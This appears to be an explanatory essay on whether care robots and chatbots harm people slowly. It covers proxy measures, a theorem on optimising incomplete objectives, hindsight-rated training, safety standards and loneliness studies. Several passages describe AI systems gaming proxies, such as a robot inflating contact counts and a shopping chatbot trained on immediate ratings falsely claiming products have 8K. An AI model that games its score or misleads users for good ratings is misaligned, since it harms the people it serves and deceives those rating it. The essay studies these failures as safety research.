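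In a well-known medical failure, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks because those heartbeats predict death. In a trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The researchers had admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats decreased on the drugs, so the surrogate measure had improved in every patient.

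A care robot could do something similar with grip strength. A weak grip predicts trouble largely because it tends to go with weak muscles elsewhere. If the robot has the woman squeeze a rubber ball every morning, her grip improves and so does the forecast for her legs, but her legs get no stronger. A robot could just as easily inflate a measure of social contact by placing five short video calls a day while the visits they replace stop. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* describes the evidence on robots and loneliness as mixed. Some studies suggest that household and video-calling robots reduce family visits, and others find that companion robots reduce loneliness.

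Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Students who used the chatbot felt less negative afterwards than those who journaled, but they were no less lonely at the end of the two weeks. Only those who texted another student were less lonely, by about 9 per cent according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*. A designer who used each day's mood as an early surrogate for loneliness would have approved the chatbot.

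### A score that leaves something out

A surrogate becomes less reliable when a robot optimizes it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose score includes only some of them. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C represents this limit.

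Their main theorem states when leaving something out is certain to be costly. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the set

$$\{\,s:\;C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

is compact, which here means that it is closed and does not extend without limit in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns are a typical reason, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less compared with what it takes from the others.

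Under that condition, a robot that keeps improving any fixed score that omits at least one attribute will, if it continues for as long as it can, eventually bring the person's utility down to or below any given level u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on the robot's optimisation method. If the condition does not hold, the loss isn't guaranteed for at least one incomplete score.

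Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose score includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community wellbeing. The same arithmetic applies to the care robot. Suppose the woman's wellbeing is the sum of four numbers, which measure finished chores, safety today, strength and friendships. Because her time and energy are limited, the squares of these numbers can add up to at most 100. The robot's score includes only chores and safety, and the robot raises them by reducing strength and friendships equally.

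| Chores and safety (each) | Strength and friendships (each) | Robot's score | Her wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot helps her, because her house was unsafe and full of undone chores. Her wellbeing peaks at 20 and then falls, but the score keeps rising. Someone who tested the robot in its first months would have correctly found that a higher score went with a better life.

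Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from a score. Even if a designer intends to count the woman's strength, a loss that takes five years to become measurable does not affect this year's score.

The theorem does not predict when the damage will happen, and it assumes a robot able to pursue its score to the limit. A robot that can only carry cups may never get past the second row of the table. The amount of damage also depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Leaving out only the tidiness of the garden shed may do little harm even if the shed gets as untidy as it can, but leaving out strength could result in the woman becoming bedridden.

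### Changing the score along the way

In principle, the robot could avoid the loss by holding every omitted attribute constant, but it would need to know what those attributes were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine a remedy in which a person changes the score at regular intervals. At each review, she includes the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

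The sensitivity of attribute i is how much her utility would rise if a small amount of the limited resource went to that attribute. In the table's first row, the sensitivity is 1/2 for chores and safety and 1/14 for strength and friendships, so the robot's original score is the right one. By the second row, all four sensitivities are equal and she should stop the robot. If nobody reviews the score until the third row, she will have lost all her gains.

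They prove that each small step then makes the person better off, as long as the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from an omitted attribute only what it needs to improve the score. Without that assumption, a robot could destroy her strength for a tiny gain in tidiness, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. The improvement also requires that the robot not change the world too much between reviews. If the robot can also hold the other attributes constant, and each review picks the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state.

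In this model, the person sees the full state of the world at every review, but some of the damage to the woman's legs isn't visible yet. If two years of sitting cause a loss that she notices only in the third year, monthly reviews of the score won't protect her during the first two. The robot would have to change her life slowly relative to both the time between reviews and the delay before harm becomes visible. She also has to judge how much each attribute matters, and people who adapt to a loss often rate it as less serious.

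### Judging advice after seeing where it led

When people rate a chatbot's answers for training right after reading them, they have to guess the outcome, and the answer itself can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces *hindsight simulation*, in which an AI model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the rater sees that outcome before rating the answer.

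One test compared shopping-advice chatbots trained on immediate ratings with ones trained on ratings given in hindsight. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. During training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings.

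Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people. The researchers scored each decision from 1, for buying the cheapest product that met the customer's requirement, to −1, for buying a product that didn't meet it. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
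| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they could not be used to detect that one chatbot was leading people into bad purchases. On average, customers would have done better buying nothing than taking its advice.

For the care robot, the method would mean showing the woman at 80 a simulation of herself at 90, after ten years of having everything fetched for her, and then asking whether the robot should fetch the cup. She would be judging that life before she had grown used to it. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's answer cannot influence what the simulation shows. But if the simulator leaves out muscle loss, the woman at 90 will look comfortable and well, and the robot will wrongly learn to fetch the cup.

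Nobody can yet check a forecast of how ten years with a home robot will affect someone, whereas a shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution by looking at it. Liang and colleagues say that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long, multi-stage processes, and that these will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

### Contact limits and worn joints

The most precise measurements of harm from robots concern single contacts. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, includes the contact limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016). The specification sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body, with separate limits for clamping and brief bumps. The force limit for the chest is 140 newtons if the robot traps a person against something and 280 newtons for a bump. The pressure limits come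 from a study in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt.

A designer can test a robot arm against these limits in an afternoon. But like the single-step limits described earlier, they don't account for how often contacts happen. Limits based on healthy adults are also a poor guide for the skin of an 85-year-old who takes blood thinners. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

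Researchers who study physical work have better tools for repeated loads. Gallagher and colleagues (2017) developed the Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool, which treats the lower back somewhat like a metal part that cracks after many small loads. Engineers calculate the damage to such a part as

$$D=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

where nᵢ is how many times load i has occurred and Nᵢ is how many times the part could bear that load before failing. It fails when D reaches 1. Suppose a robot hands a worker boxes that her back could bear a million times. At 500 boxes a day and 250 days a year, D reaches 1 after eight years, although no single box came near a dangerous weight. The formula ignores healing, so it overstates the damage to a living back that gets enough rest.

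*Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (Peternel et al., 2018) describes a robot that estimates its human partner's muscle fatigue during sawing and polishing. The robot learns the task from the partner and takes over the heavy part once fatigue reaches a set level. This rule suits a worker with too much to lift, but a home robot that followed it would spare a person the effort that keeps them strong. The fatigue estimate also falls with rest, so it cannot track changes over years.

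Whether warehouse robots look safe can depend on which injuries are counted. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that severe injuries were about 40 per cent less frequent in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without, but less severe injuries were about 77 per cent more frequent. A company that counted only severe injuries would have recorded only the improvement.

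### Living with a robot or a chatbot

The longest studies of robots in older people's homes are small. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. They enjoyed the conversations, and four wanted to keep using the robot, but standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Staying the same for 18 months could be a good result at that age, but a study of five women with no comparison group cannot show whether it was.

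Studies with comparison groups tend to be much shorter. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had a care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved significantly more in the robot group. It also describes a pilot with no control group, in which 15 people became less lonely after repeated sessions with a robot called LOVOT. Users of another robot, Hyodol, showed no statistically significant change.

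Even a well-designed trial can rule out a long-term comparison from the start. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a trial of 73 lonely people over 65 who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half received a robot for four weeks and used it to talk to human operators and relatives. According to *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, which analysed the same trial, the others then received the robot too. This was fair to the participants, but it left no comparison group without a robot after the first month.

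Chatbots have more users than robots, so researchers can run larger studies. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

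People who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Fang and colleagues did not randomise the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. They did randomly assign participants to text or voice. At the same amount of use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study. A robot that works eight hours a day would pass that total on its first day.

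*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 21-day trial in which some people talked to the chatbot Replika every day and others played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that among 183 participants, the chatbot made no difference on average to loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

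The studies that last a year are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who stayed heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of this link. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

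Dunigan Folk and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, according to Adevărul. Those who used chatbots more felt lonelier in the following period, and those who felt lonelier were more likely to return to chatbots. Both effects were small. If loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, a small effect could grow over ten years, but it could also level off after the first year.

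The most relevant experiment for a robot that fetches cups is about practical help rather than companionship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84 per cent used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group met more people in person. Some of them said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would usually have got from AI.

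A care robot could have the reverse effect, because when it carries the laundry, the neighbour who used to help loses a reason to visit. Some of the break's effects took time to appear. Two weeks after it ended, the group that had given up AI for longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. The break also helped people more if they had had a ChatGPT account for longer, whereas hours of daily use made no difference. This is consistent with an effect that builds over time, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

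The experiment provides limited evidence about effects over a decade. Participants knew which group they were in, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. Losing a tool that people have organised their lives around is also different from never having had it.

### How long a study has to be

A four-week study covers less than 1 per cent of ten years, and it is even worse at detecting slow harm than that figure suggests. In the table, a robot again lowers each woman's mobility score by 0.01 points a day, and women's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows roughly how many women each group would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss by the usual statistical standard.

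| Length of the study | Loss by the end | Women needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.28 points | 20,000 |
| Six months | 1.8 points | 470 |
| One year | 3.65 points | 120 |
| Two years | 7.3 points | 30 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the required number of women to a quarter, because the loss doubles while the spread of scores stays the same. In practice the spread would widen and some women would drop out, so the longer studies would need more people than the table shows. Even so, a four-week trial with 73 participants would almost certainly miss a loss that reaches 36.5 points in ten years, and its researchers could truthfully report no significant effect on mobility.

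A company that cannot supply every customer at once could decide by lottery who waits a year for a robot, and measure both groups' leg strength as well as their mood. Once everyone has a robot, it could adapt the method of the ChatGPT experiment. On a few randomly chosen days, with the daughter in the room, the robot would leave the cup in the kitchen and record whether the woman could fetch it. This would show what she can still do without help, which ordinary records of the robot's work cannot. To tell how much of any decline came from the robot and how much from age, the company would still need records of similar women who never had a robot.
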